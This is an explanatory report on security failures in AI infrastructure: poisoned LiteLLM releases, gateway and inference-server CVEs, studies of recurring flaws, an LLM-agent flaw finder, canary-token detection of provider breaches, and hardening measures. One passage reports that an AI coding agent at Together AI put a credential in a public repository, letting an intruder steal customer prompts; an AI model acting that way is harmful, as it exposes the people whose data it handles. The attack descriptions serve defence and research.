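4. The attacker proposed changing the release process so that it would take its code from a malicious repository. Nobody approved the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions.
5. On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

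The last step would normally have required a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That same week, the company had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers publish, because it was releasing bug fixes more often than usual. Jensen and Wang point out that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, although this would have been easier to notice.

Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI for 1 hour and 43 minutes. The Docker images stayed up for almost another hour because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the affected images included those labeled "latest" and "main-stable", so this time users of the official image were not safe. The malware again ran whenever Python started. It also copied the provider keys from the gateway's database, along with browser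 passwords and tokens for AI coding tools. In LiteLLM's own systems, too, the attacker had mainly looked for keys to AI models.

### PyTorch in 2022 and Ultralytics in 2024

PyTorch had suffered a similar attack in December 2022. Its experimental "nightly" version needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers kept on their own download site. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, so an attacker uploaded a malicious package under it. When the installer found the name in both places, it took the PyPI package. For about five days, people who installed the nightly version on Linux received a program that could steal SSH keys and other files. PyTorch's developers removed the dependency, renamed the package and reserved the new name on PyPI.

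In December 2024, an attacker proposed a code change to Ultralytics, a project whose software recognizes objects in images, from a branch whose name contained system commands. An automated workflow pasted the name into a script, which ran the commands and let the attacker tamper with stored files that the release process used. The project's own build system then published two versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. Two more malicious versions followed within days, uploaded with an old PyPI token that the developers had not revoked.

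| Attack | Step that failed | Did the project's own build system make the package? |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | Choosing where to download a dependency from | No |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Handling an outsider's text safely, then revoking an old token | Yes for two versions, no for two |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Keeping publishing passwords away from an outside tool | No |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Revoking a leaked key | Yes |

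Users who check where a package was built can reject one that an attacker uploaded directly. That check would not have helped with LiteLLM 1.107.0, because LiteLLM's official build system had built it. Since 15 November, LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored key, so there is no signing key to steal. An attacker who controls the build system could still use it to sign malware.

### A break-in through the running gateway

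The LiteLLM gateway also had flaws that other attackers could exploit without tampering with its releases. In August 2026, Microsoft described an attack on a gateway exposed to the internet. Microsoft could not confirm how the attackers got in, but thinks they probably combined two flaws.

The first, CVE-2026-42271, involves MCP, the standard through which AI applications use outside tools. Some MCP tools are programs on the same machine, which LiteLLM starts with a command. LiteLLM had a function for testing new tools that ran whatever command the user entered. Anyone with a valid key could use this function until version 1.83.7 restricted it to administrators. LiteLLM describes what seems to be the same weakness under another number, CVE-2026-30623.

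The second flaw, CVE-2026-48710, could remove the need for a key. It was in Starlette, the web toolkit that LiteLLM uses. Starlette did not properly check the Host header, which names the site a web request is for. On gateways with certain settings, an outsider could forge this name to get past the login check and reach management functions. LiteLLM version 1.84.0 fixed this.

Once inside, the attackers read the gateway's environment variables, which included provider keys, the master key and its database address and password. They used the password to copy two database tables, one with each model's settings and keys and the other with the virtual keys. They also installed XMRig, removed rival miners' scheduled tasks and added an SSH key so they could return.

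Microsoft recommends keeping provider keys in a dedicated secret store rather than in environment variables. This makes theft harder and lets the operator record each access, but keys can still be stolen because the gateway must be able to fetch them. Replacing stolen keys works only after the operator has removed the attacker. Microsoft also investigated a separate attack on the document-search program RAGFlow, in which the attackers altered the function that saves provider keys so that it sent them each newly entered key. A victim who replaced the keys before removing the attackers would have given them the new keys as well.

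### Flaws in checking who may do what

Two more flaws made news in October 2026. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Check Point found ways for anyone with an account to take over a gateway. CVE-2026-35029 let ordinary users change the gateway's running configuration and make it load a malicious Python module from cloud storage. CVE-2026-59823, a server-side request forgery flaw, let a user redirect the gateway's outgoing requests. LiteLLM attaches the provider's key to these requests, so redirecting one could send the key to the attacker.

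LiteLLM fixed the flaws long before they drew publicity. It repaired CVE-2026-35029 in version 1.83.0, released on 30 March, and Palmer lists both flaws as fixed by 1.83.9. By July, LiteLLM had reached version 1.91.

Shriki found a login flaw that attackers could exploit without an account. LiteLLM's MCP interface accepts its own keys as well as tokens for outside services such as GitHub. When a key failed LiteLLM's check, the code treated it as a token for an outside service and let the caller in with an empty identity, so even a single letter worked as a key. The attacker could then use any tool that the operator had opened to all users, such as a calendar or a company database. This flaw, CVE-2026-59822, is in the KEV catalog, and Wiz saw attackers exploit it on its decoy servers.

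Many gateways were even easier to break into because they accepted the default master key or required no key at all. This was true of about 295 (9.6%) of the 3,074 gateways that Shriki's team found on the internet. Anyone who connected to one of these could act as an administrator. LiteLLM lets administrators add their own Python code to check prompts and answers, and Shriki showed that an administrator could use this code to take over the server with root privileges (CVE-2026-59821).

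### Whether to update at once or wait

Installing fixes immediately helps protect a running gateway from attacks on known flaws. Attackers exploited marimo less than ten hours after its advisory and Langflow within 20 hours. But an operator who installed the newest LiteLLM release on the morning of 24 March or 21 October would have installed malware.

PyPI suggests a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore versions published within a set period, such as the last three days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM releases, since each was available for less than three hours. It would have helped less with torchtriton, which was available for about five days. A cooldown also depends on someone finding the malware before the period ends. Security researchers routinely scan new packages on PyPI, but the March attack was discovered because an ordinary user's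 computer crashed.

Avoiding updates altogether is worse. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users that version 1.82.6 was safe. It contained no malware, but anyone who stayed on it would still have been exposed to CVE-2026-35029 and CVE-2026-42208. The latter is an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks callers' keys, and it affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6.

The usual compromise is to delay ordinary updates but install security fixes at once. Dependabot and Renovate, two popular tools that update dependencies, do this by default, but they normally need an advisory to identify a release as a security fix. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) argues that attackers no longer wait for an advisory, because anyone can have an AI model compare a new release with the previous one and identify the flaw that the developers fixed. If so, a fix released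 without an advisory could alert attackers while the cooldown keeps it from users.

LiteLLM has responded by giving some users the most serious fixes privately before publishing them. It first tried this with a flaw that let outsiders become administrators, but only on gateways with an enterprise license. Customers with that license could download the fix from 6 October, three weeks before LiteLLM published it. Jensen and colleagues consider the trial a success, although it ran a week longer than planned because LiteLLM struggled to reach every customer and confirm that they had updated. The trial also required the developers to build and publish every release twice, in the same month that they relaxed the approval rule for releases.

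Releasing a fix privately to paying customers is fair when the flaw affects only them. If it also affects users of the free version, they remain vulnerable for longer, and an attacker might obtain the fix by becoming a customer or stealing a customer's password. LiteLLM is considering how to include these users, but a fix is harder to keep secret when more people receive it early.

How long most operators can safely wait to install a new release depends on who can reach the gateway. If only a few trusted programs on a private network can connect to it, a three-day delay adds little risk. A gateway open to the internet needs security fixes within hours, which leaves its operator almost no time to find out whether a new release is safe.

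## What the cases share, how common the flaws are, and why the field lags

In most of the cases so far, a stranger could use a powerful function that the developers meant for someone else. The table lists one example from each part of the stack, and two from the group that includes notebooks.

| Case | Kind of flaw | Login needed? | Known attacks | First known attack after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
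| Ray, CVE-2023-48022 | Missing authentication | No | Two campaigns | About 3 months |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-3059 | Deserialization | No | None tied to this flaw | — |
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-33626 | SSRF | No | On a decoy | About 3.5 days |
| PyTorch, CVE-2025-32434 | Unsafe model loading | No, but a victim must load a file | None | — |
| llama.cpp, CVE-2026-137567 | Out-of-bounds write | No | None | — |
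| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | Container escape | Attacker's image must run on the host | None | — |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | Code injection | No | On decoys | 20 hours |
| marimo, CVE-2026-39987 | Missing authentication | No | On decoys | 10 hours |
| MONAI Label, CVE-2026-133968 | Path traversal | No | On university servers | 10 weeks before disclosure |
| Kubeflow dashboards, 2020 | Exposed by operators | No | On tens of clusters | No advisory |
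| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271 | Command injection | A key, unless combined with a second flaw | On a real gateway | Unknown |

Attackers have mostly used flaws that are easy to exploit. In the seven rows with known attacks, they sent ordinary requests, such as submitting a job, opening a terminal or uploading a file, without needing to know anything about the machine's memory. Their aims were also similar. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes stolen credentials and cryptocurrency miners on exposed AI servers, and Oligo had found much the same on Ray clusters.

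Some of this pattern reflects where researchers can look, since decoys miss malicious model files and container escapes. SGLang's broker was as easy to attack as anything in the table. No attack on it is known, but that may mean only that nobody was watching that port.

The times are not directly comparable either. Researchers worked out the three months for Ray from traces on victims' machines, while the times for LMDeploy, Langflow and marimo come from decoys that were already running or that researchers set up within hours of the advisory. Attackers have probably become faster since 2024, but by less than the drop from months to hours suggests.

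### Mistakes that recur across projects

Dong and colleagues measured how often the same mistake appears in different projects. They collected 597 records of flaws disclosed since January 2024 from advisory databases, companies' reports and the bug-bounty site huntr, then merged duplicates, which left 251 flaws in 18 projects. Of these flaws, 232 had enough public detail to show how an attack works.

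The researchers then grouped the flaws by what the software was doing and what went wrong. The largest group that spanned several projects was requests that exhaust an inference server's resources, with 16 flaws in four projects. Access-control bypasses were second, with 13 flaws in four projects. The SSRF and model-loading flaws mentioned earlier were fewer, at 11 and nine, but affected more projects. These four groups contain 49 of the 232 flaws, or 21%. Recurring mistakes are common enough to be worth searching for, though most of the flaws belong to smaller groups.

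### InfraScope: looking for a known flaw elsewhere

InfraScope, the tool that Dong and colleagues built for this search, divides the work among three language-model agents:

1. One agent describes the published flaw, including where the attacker's data enters, how it travels and which check is missing. It also sorts the new project's files by their role, such as loading models or querying databases.
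2. Another agent reads the new project. It begins with the parts that do the same job as the flawed code, continues with the parts directly connected to those, and reads the rest last.
3. A third agent checks each suspected flaw against the code and, where possible, tries to exploit it in an isolated container.

The researchers compared InfraScope with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and Vulnhalla, which uses a language model to filter the results of a conventional code scanner. They gave all three tools the same eight published flaws and 20 projects. The last column shows how much text the language models read and wrote.

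| Tool | Real flaws reported | False reports | Real flaws missed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfraScope | 24 | 7 | 45 | 52 million |
| Claude Code | 25 | 39 | 44 | 384 million |
| Vulnhalla | 10 | 16 | 59 | 15 million |

InfraScope wastes less of people's time than Claude Code, since about 77% of its reports were correct, compared with 39% of Claude Code's. But it found only 24 of the 69 real flaws on the researchers' list, or 35%, so a project in which it finds nothing may still be unsafe. Many of the missed flaws were in GPT-SoVITS, a program that imitates voices, where InfraScope reached its three-round limit before opening the relevant files. With more rounds it found them, at about three times the cost.

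The seven false reports arose mostly because InfraScope could not determine who was supposed to have access. For example, it flagged a notebook function in NVIDIA's robot simulator, Isaac Sim, for running whatever code the user types. The function is designed to do that, and the user already controls the machine. People also disagree about who is supposed to have access, as the dispute over Ray's missing login shows.

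The researchers also tried InfraScope within a single project, the AI agent program OpenClaw. OpenClaw could restrict its agent to approved commands, but its check overlooked a command hidden inside quotation marks, which the operating system's shell would still run. Starting from this flaw, InfraScope found three related ones. It found the last only after the researchers corrected its map of the code. In all, the tool found more than 20 new flaws. Developers had acknowledged 11 of them by the time of the paper, and four had CVE numbers.

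Dong and colleagues chose popular or active projects that had similar counterparts, which made shared flaws more likely. Their results therefore don't show how many AI projects overall share a flaw with another project.

### Ordinary weaknesses, sometimes reached through a model

Shifat and colleagues found only familiar coding weaknesses in the 295 advisories they studied, but their method made this result likely. Advisories label flaws from a standard list of weaknesses in ordinary software, so someone who reports an unusual flaw has to choose the nearest match. For example, "code injection" correctly describes the mistake in Flowise's spreadsheet feature but leaves out that the attacker gets a language model to write the code.

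Two of the researchers read 100 of the advisories to see what the labels left out. They sorted them using a list of ten risks specific to language-model applications from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. They assigned 44% to supply-chain risks, 20% to "excessive agency" (giving a model more power than it should have), and 18% to prompt injection, in which an attacker's text manipulates the model. They assigned more than a third of the advisories to several of the risks.

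The two annotators agreed well, but the supply-chain category is too broad to be very informative. It covers weaknesses in models, data, tools and dependencies, so almost any flaw in a shared package could count. The other two categories are more informative because they suggest that a language model can give attackers a new way to exploit a familiar type of flaw.

### How long flaws stay hidden

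In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked up known flaws in the 482 Python packages imported by the public code of 52 open language models, and found 890. For each flaw, they measured the time from the release of the first affected version to the day the flaw became public.

Half of the flaws had been present for more than 56.2 months, compared with a median of 39 months in a similar study of Python packages in general. The difference doesn't prove that AI developers are worse at finding flaws, because many of the 482 packages are general tools that other Python programs also use, and some are part of Python itself. A flaw can also stay hidden for five years only in a package at least that old, so the result hardly applies to newer packages such as vLLM and SGLang.

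The maintenance figures are more direct evidence. Among the models that came with a list of required packages, 75.8% listed at least one package version with a known flaw, although an attacker may have had no way to reach it. Only 17.3% of the 52 projects had ever merged a change that dealt with a vulnerability. When projects updated a package, half of the updates came within 11 days of a safe version's release. Most teams apparently failed to respond to security problems at all, rather than responding slowly.

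Many of these repositories accompany a research paper, and nobody promised to maintain them. That makes the problem less alarming, but it becomes dangerous when a company builds a product on one of them.

### AI tools in the KEV catalog

By early December 2026, the KEV catalog contained at least 11 flaws in the AI tools covered here. Langflow had six, LiteLLM at least two, and Ray, marimo and MONAI Label one each. Including Starlette and Kestra, which many non-AI systems also use, would bring the total to at least 13.

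Ten of the 11 entered the catalog in 2026, making up about 3% of the 324 additions that KBY Technologies counted up to 27 November. Microsoft accounted for 41. AI software is a new and growing part of the catalog, but attackers still have many other targets.

The catalog is far from complete. It lists half as many exploited Langflow flaws as VulnCheck does and omits the Ray flaw exploited in both ShadowRay campaigns.

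### What the counts miss

CVE counts leave out problems that never received a CVE number. The exposed Kubeflow dashboards of 2020 and the Jupyter servers without passwords gave attackers complete control, but because operators had changed a setting. Llama.cpp's maintainers had stopped writing advisories for the RPC server by mid-2025, so a low count for that component could reflect their policy rather than its safety. NEAR AI's breach doesn't add to SGLang's count because the company published no CVE number.

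Hosted services are another gap, because their owners often fix flaws without a CVE. Attackers broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 through parts of the service that executed code from datasets, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company closed those routes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials, and its users had no software of their own to update.

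Scrutiny is also very uneven. Dong and colleagues sampled 688 projects, but the 251 flaws they collected come from only 18 of them, an average of 14 each. The others can't all be safe, and MONAI Label's flaw shows that even a simple mistake can go unreported. A project with many CVEs may simply have attracted more researchers, so a low CVE count is a poor reason to choose an inference server.

### Three providers robbed without knowing it

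The largest gap is intrusions that nobody notices. HD Moore of Dragos, a company that mainly protects industrial systems, found a way to detect some of them, described in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). From July to November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and a set of fake credentials, including keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. These are canary tokens, secrets whose only use is to reveal that someone has read them. If somebody tried one of the keys, Dragos could look up which prompt had contained it and which provider had received that prompt.

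Attackers had broken into at least three inference providers, the earliest in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest theft. Dragos had sent about 200 Amazon keys, each once and to a single provider, during a few short periods in late October. The attacker got every request Dragos sent in those periods and began testing some of the keys within hours. The attacker used the keys to list storage folders, search for more passwords and try to create new accounts. Real customers' prompts had passed through the same systems and were almost certainly stolen too.

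The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model, so the attacker was copying traffic near the point where it arrived. A gateway such as LiteLLM would be near that point, but so would many other programs, and how the attacker got in is not public. The study shows that providers can miss a serious intrusion for months, but it can't establish that the kinds of flaw in the table were responsible.

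It also doesn't give a breach rate, which would require the number of providers tested as well as the number breached. The method probably misses thieves who read stolen prompts for business secrets and ignore the keys, because they would set off no alarm.

A visit to one of the links is weaker evidence of theft than the use of a key, because automatic systems open links for many reasons. One Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. It did so even for about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", settings that are supposed to limit what a provider keeps. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, later explained that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and visited them, as *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports. Visiting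 users' links in this way is a privacy failure, but it is different from a break-in.

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many providers, responded by dropping three of them. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) adds that the company removed the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, and that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December, and they may not be the three that Dragos found to be breached.

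One provider, Together AI, told customers in *Security event* (2026) that a leak had affected some prompts from June and July. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that an AI coding agent had put a credential in a public code repository. An intruder used it to download prompts that the company had saved for testing, including five of the researchers' fake credentials. Dragos has not said whether Together AI is one of its three. Updating an inference server would not have prevented this leak.

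### Why the same mistakes keep appearing

The explanation that fits the most cases is that developers assumed only trusted people could reach their software. This accounts for Ray's missing login, SGLang's sockets, llama.cpp's RPC server and the Kubeflow dashboard. It doesn't account for malicious model files or Langflow's public pages, which its developers built for strangers to use. Developers outside AI have made the same assumption. The databases MongoDB and Redis once accepted commands without a password by default, and their developers tightened the defaults after many operators had exposed their databases to the internet.

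Research origins may explain some of the flaws. Jupyter and MONAI Label began as tools for people working with their own data, and many of the repositories that Liu and colleagues studied have had no security maintenance. But research origins don't explain the flaws in Triton and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which are a large company's products, or in Langflow and LiteLLM, which were always meant for building applications.

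**Copied code.** Copying spread the ShadowMQ flaw from vLLM to SGLang, and a search for the copied lines could have found it. InfraScope's results suggest that this is only part of the story. The LLaMA-Factory flaw led it to 12 others in three projects, including ms-swift, whose code is different. (InfraScope looks for repeated mistakes in different code, so its results can't show how they compare in number with copied ones.)

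Developers' priorities explain the lag better than the speed of development does. AI projects do develop quickly, but frequent releases also give them more chances to publish fixes, and SGLang missed several. In three of the cases, a choice that was convenient at first later harmed someone else: pickle saved SGLang's developers from designing a message format, auto-login let new users try Langflow at once, and Ray's maintainers put off adding a login partly because it could break existing clusters.

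These projects may have too few people handling security, though none of the studies counted them. SGLang's and MONAI's maintainers did not answer coordinators' reports, and llama.cpp's issue tracker closed one automatically. A shortage would explain slow fixes better than it explains the original mistakes. Large teams have trouble too; NVIDIA's first fix for its Container Toolkit was incomplete.

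### Is the field just young and closely watched?

Another view is that AI software is no worse than other open-source software, and that researchers find many flaws in it because it is new and they are examining it intensively. A good deal of evidence supports this. Pwn2Own added an AI category in 2025, VulnCheck set up its decoys in 2026, and language-model agents have made it easier to search code. Even in PyTorch, which researchers had already tested heavily, new fuzzers found dozens of bugs. Additions to the KEV catalog also rose by 45% in a year across all software, so AI tools are part of a wider increase.

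Comparison with other software partly supports this view. The same kinds of weaknesses are common elsewhere, and so is slow repair. An earlier study of 698 Python packages, which Shifat and colleagues cite, found that more than half of the flaws had no fix when they became public. SGLang and LMCache had no patches at disclosure either, which was bad for their users but not unusual.

Close attention does not seem to be the whole explanation, because it should also lead researchers to find flaws soon after developers introduce them, and that has not always happened. Stepansky reported the flaw in SGLang's broker after three months, but a flaw in Triton that ordinary requests could trigger lasted more than five years. Liu and colleagues also found longer delays and somewhat more severe flaws in AI projects' dependencies than in Python packages generally, although the age of the packages could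 explain part of the delay.

None of these studies compares AI servers with similar ordinary servers of the same age and popularity, which would be the fairest test. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether AI software has more flaws per line of code.

The evidence that the field lags is what developers did after they had been warned. Python's documentation carried a warning about pickle long before inference servers existed, and vLLM's flaw had been public for six months when SGLang's developers added another socket that unpickled messages from strangers. Ray's developers added a login two years after researchers reported that it had none, and about 20 months after the first mining campaign became public. The field's youth and the close attention it gets can explain why researchers find so many flaws, but not why known flaws stayed open for so long.

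## Hardening the stack

Operators and developers could have stopped most of the known attacks with ordinary controls. The table rates six kinds of control against the 11 cases compared earlier and LiteLLM's poisoned releases. "Yes" means the control would have stopped the attack, and "partly" means it would have kept out some attackers or reduced the harm.

| Case | Safe defaults | Network limits | Data-only formats | Isolation | Supply-chain checks | Memory safety |
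|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray without a login | Yes | Yes | — | — | — | — |
| SGLang's message broker | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | — | — |
| LMDeploy's image fetching | Partly | Partly | — | — | — | — |
| PyTorch's model loader | — | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | — |
| llama.cpp's RPC server | Yes | Yes | — | — | — | Yes |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | — | — | — | Yes | — | — |
| Langflow's public pages | Partly | Partly | — | — | — | — |
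| marimo's terminal | Yes | Yes | — | — | — | — |
| MONAI Label's uploads | Yes | Yes | — | — | — | — |
| Kubeflow dashboards | Yes | Yes | — | — | — | — |
| LiteLLM gateway | Yes | Yes | — | — | — | — |
| LiteLLM's poisoned releases | — | Partly | — | — | Yes | — |
| **Stopped** | 7 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Either safe defaults or network limits would have stopped the same seven attacks. Both are still worthwhile, because developers forget login checks and operators open firewalls by mistake. Nothing in the table fully stops the attacks on LMDeploy and Langflow. These attacks used functions that operators deliberately offer to strangers, so the only full remedy was to fix the code.

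The totals don't measure severity. Isolation would have stopped only one of these attacks, but that one could expose every customer on a shared machine.

### Safe defaults

A program with safe defaults requires a login for every function, listens only on 127.0.0.1, and leaves its riskiest functions off. vLLM does some of this. Its debugging functions and its ability to load new adapters while the server runs are off until an operator turns them on.

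vLLM's access key is optional and covers only part of the interface. Even with a key set, anyone who can connect to a server that generates text can call /update_weights, which can change the model. vLLM's current security guide therefore recommends a reverse proxy, a separate program that receives every request and forwards only those for approved functions. An older edition of the guide did not mention the key's limits.

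Defaults can also limit request size. vLLM now rejects images of more than about 179 million pixels. The white image of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels described earlier has 14 times as many.

### Network limits

vLLM's maintainers tell operators to put machines that share a model on an isolated network, and to block all incoming connections except those to the public interface. Operators can apply the same idea to the special high-speed networks that carry GPU traffic. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (2026) describes a two-machine vLLM deployment in which that network also keeps Kubernetes namespaces apart.

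Limits on outgoing connections help after a break-in. The malware in LiteLLM's March releases sent stolen passwords to a look-alike web address, which a list of approved addresses would have blocked. Such a list is less useful if the attacker uses a site the operator has to allow, as when the marimo attacker hosted malware on Hugging Face. Operators can avoid this by keeping approved models on an internal server and blocking the public site, but then someone has to copy over every new model.

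The most important outgoing address to block is usually 169.254.169.254, the metadata address where cloud machines obtain credentials. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, which documents the isolation options in Google's Kubernetes service, shows that stronger isolation doesn't always block it. Pods in the gVisor sandbox cannot reach the node's metadata, but pods in small virtual machines can until the operator adds a network rule.

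### Data-only formats

Switching to JSON, msgpack or safetensors would have stopped the attacks on SGLang's broker and PyTorch's loader, provided the programs also rejected the old formats. Executable formats can remain in less obvious places, such as caches. vLLM loads some of its cache files without checking who wrote them, and some of those files can run code, so anyone who can write to a shared cache folder may be able to take over the server.

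Even in a data-only format, a mostly empty embedding of a few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gigabytes. Before expanding an embedding, vLLM now checks its declared size and rejects anything over 2 GiB.

Allowlists are also safer than blocklists outside file formats. When vLLM starts on several machines through Ray, it copies the first machine's environment variables to the others, except for a few it excludes by default and any on the operator's blocklist. If the operator lists the Amazon key but forgets the Hugging Face token, vLLM will copy the token to every machine, and the operator will see no error.

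### gVisor, Kata Containers and micro virtual machines

Programs in an ordinary container send their system calls, such as requests to open a file, directly to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let them escape the container. Google's gVisor puts another program, the Sentry, in between. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry handles each call with its own code and can make only a small set of calls to the host. An attacker would normally have to take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in the host kernel that those few calls can reach.

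Kata Containers instead runs each pod in a lightweight virtual machine (microVM) with its own Linux kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. Google Cloud reports that a gVisor sandbox starts in under 200 milliseconds, while a microVM takes one to two seconds and uses 130 MiB of memory and a quarter of a processor core. Neither the startup time nor the resource use matters much for a model that takes minutes to load.

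GPUs weaken gVisor's protection because the host's driver still runs the program's GPU commands. gVisor passes on only the commands it supports, and its *TPU Support* describes the same approach for Google's AI chips. A flaw in a supported command could still let an attacker into the host's kernel. Google Cloud warns that gVisor does not protect against all NVIDIA driver flaws, and advises against time-sharing a GPU between sandboxed pods.

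A virtual machine usually gets a GPU through passthrough, in which the host gives it direct control of the whole device. The driver then runs in the virtual machine's kernel, so a driver flaw does not by itself give access to the host. If each customer has a separate virtual machine, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit also runs inside that machine, and an escape like NVIDIAScape reaches only that customer's system.

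Many lightweight virtual machine products have limited or no GPU support. Firecracker, a popular microVM program, does not support GPU passthrough, according to the hosting company Northflank, and Google's microVM pods do not support GPUs either. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Kata Containers* limits each container to one GPU. A model that needs eight GPUs would have to run in a conventional virtual machine.

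### What isolation costs on a GPU

Three tests compared virtual machines using passthrough with the same kind of hardware without virtualization. Pan ran language models on A100 GPUs (*Impact of GPU Virtualization on LLM Inference Performance*, 2026). Bitchebe and Balmau trained image and speech models on older V100s (*MaLV-OS*, 2025). The cloud company Hivenet measured how fast GPUs exchange data.

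| Test | What it measured | Result in the virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Pan, one GPU | Wait for the first token | 1.9% to 18.2% longer |
| Pan, two GPUs | Data exchange between GPUs | 1.2 GB/s instead of 14 GB/s |
| Bitchebe and Balmau, one to eight GPUs | Training time | 13% longer on average, 37% at worst |
| Hivenet, eight GPUs | Data exchange between GPUs | No loss |

After the first token, Pan's models generated text at almost normal speed. The exchange between the GPUs was slow because the virtual machine lacked a direct path between them. Hivenet's result suggests that a better configuration can avoid this loss, although Hivenet used different GPUs and sells virtual machines. The 37% figure comes from a program that did much of its image preparation on the CPU, so it is weak evidence about language models.

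There is less evidence on how much gVisor slows GPU workloads. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no slowdown for computation itself and some overhead for system calls, file access and network traffic, but gives no GPU figure. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which tested gVisor without GPUs, found that new connections took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer and sequential file reads took 20% to 40% longer. If the eight-minute model load in LMSYS's test slowed by the same percentage as those file reads, gVisor would add roughly two or three minutes to each start.

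Some operators accept weaker isolation for convenience. *Deep-dive into the deployment of an on-premise low-privileged LLM server* (Senges, 2026) explains that the security company Synacktiv decided against virtual machines because it expected them to be slower and harder to maintain. The company instead runs llama.cpp in a container with no network connection, and other programs on the host reach the server through a special file. The process has no administrator rights inside or outside the container. Each team has its own GPU, but the host's driver remains a shared weak point.

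### What passthrough leaves open

Passthrough gives a customer direct control of a physical device. The provider relies on the IOMMU to keep that device out of other customers' memory, and must clear the GPU's memory and check its firmware before the next customer uses it. The virtual machine software can also have flaws or bad settings, as SemiAnalysis's testers showed when they broke out of virtual machines.

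Separate kernels don't prevent every leak. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) examines containers and virtual machines started from the same image file. The host may keep one copy of the file in memory for all of them, so the time one takes to access it can reveal what another has been using.

Customers who share an inference server need to be separated from each other within it. vLLM answers faster when a prompt begins the same way as one it recently processed, because it reuses the stored results. An attacker can therefore guess how someone else's prompt begins and check the guess by timing the response. vLLM's guide cites research in which timing distinguished right from wrong guesses almost perfectly after eight tokens. Operators can prevent this attack by adding a different secret value, called a cache salt, to each customer's requests, though the server then reuses less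 work.

### Confidential computing

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects customers from the owner of the machine, which ordinary sandboxes don't do. The measured costs vary enormously:

- **B200 GPUs.** Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, lost 1% to 3% of inference speed with tuned software and 30% to 40% with standard settings. Training cost 10% to 13%.
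- **B300 and H200 GPUs.** Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that the delay between tokens rose by about 1% with adapted software and by 30% to over 100% with vLLM. Training lost 18% to 32%.
- **An H200.** *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a loss of 35% to 63% in tokens per second.
- **An H100.** *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports less than 10%.

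Much of the difference comes from how often the CPU sends commands to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each command took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. Their test program sent 181 commands for each step of text generation, and a step took 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the whole sequence once and replayed it with a single command, the penalty fell to 4%. (Both pairs of researchers work for companies that specialize in confidential computing, but they also published their unfavorable results.)

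A TEE does not make the inference server itself any safer, as the breach at NEAR AI showed.

### Supply-chain checks

Pinning makes an installer accept only an exact version of a package. If the operator also records each file's hash, a short value computed from its contents, the installer rejects a file that someone has changed. Anyone who had pinned LiteLLM to an older version would have avoided both malicious releases, but someone has to update the pins whenever a security fix appears.

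Trusted publishing protects the project that makes the package. PyPI checks the identity of the project's build system and gives it a short-lived credential, so there is no permanent password to steal. Trusted publishing would have made the direct uploads of March 2026 much harder, but it would not have made the October release harder.

Models can have similar protection. A publisher hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. Before loading the model, the user's software recomputes the hashes and checks them against the signed list. This detects a model that someone replaced on a shared disk or in a registry. A valid signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest, since the owner of a misleading name like "meta-1lama" could sign a malicious model. Checking a terabyte of weights at 2 GB per second adds just over eight minutes to loading, unless the software checks the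 weights as it loads them.

### Memory-safe code and its limits

Rust and Go prevent most memory errors by checking array bounds and managing memory, which Go does automatically and Rust does through strict rules. Developers can benefit without rewriting everything by starting with the code that reads untrusted files, as Hugging Face did when it wrote the core of safetensors in Rust.

Both languages let programmers bypass these protections, as Ollama's leak showed. gVisor's developers also write in Go, but they allow unsafe code only in files whose names end in "unsafe.go", so reviewers know where to look. They also ban C code from the Sentry.

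For existing C and C++ programs, compilers can add checks that detect some overflows and stop the program. This can turn a possible takeover into a crash, which still interrupts the service. The checks also miss many errors in code that calculates memory addresses directly, as fast tensor code often does.

Memory-safe languages still don't protect most GPU code. A Rust program can pass a CUDA kernel the address and length of an array, but the Rust compiler can't verify that the kernel stays within the array. NVIDIA's checking tool can catch out-of-bounds accesses during testing, but it slows programs too much for normal use.

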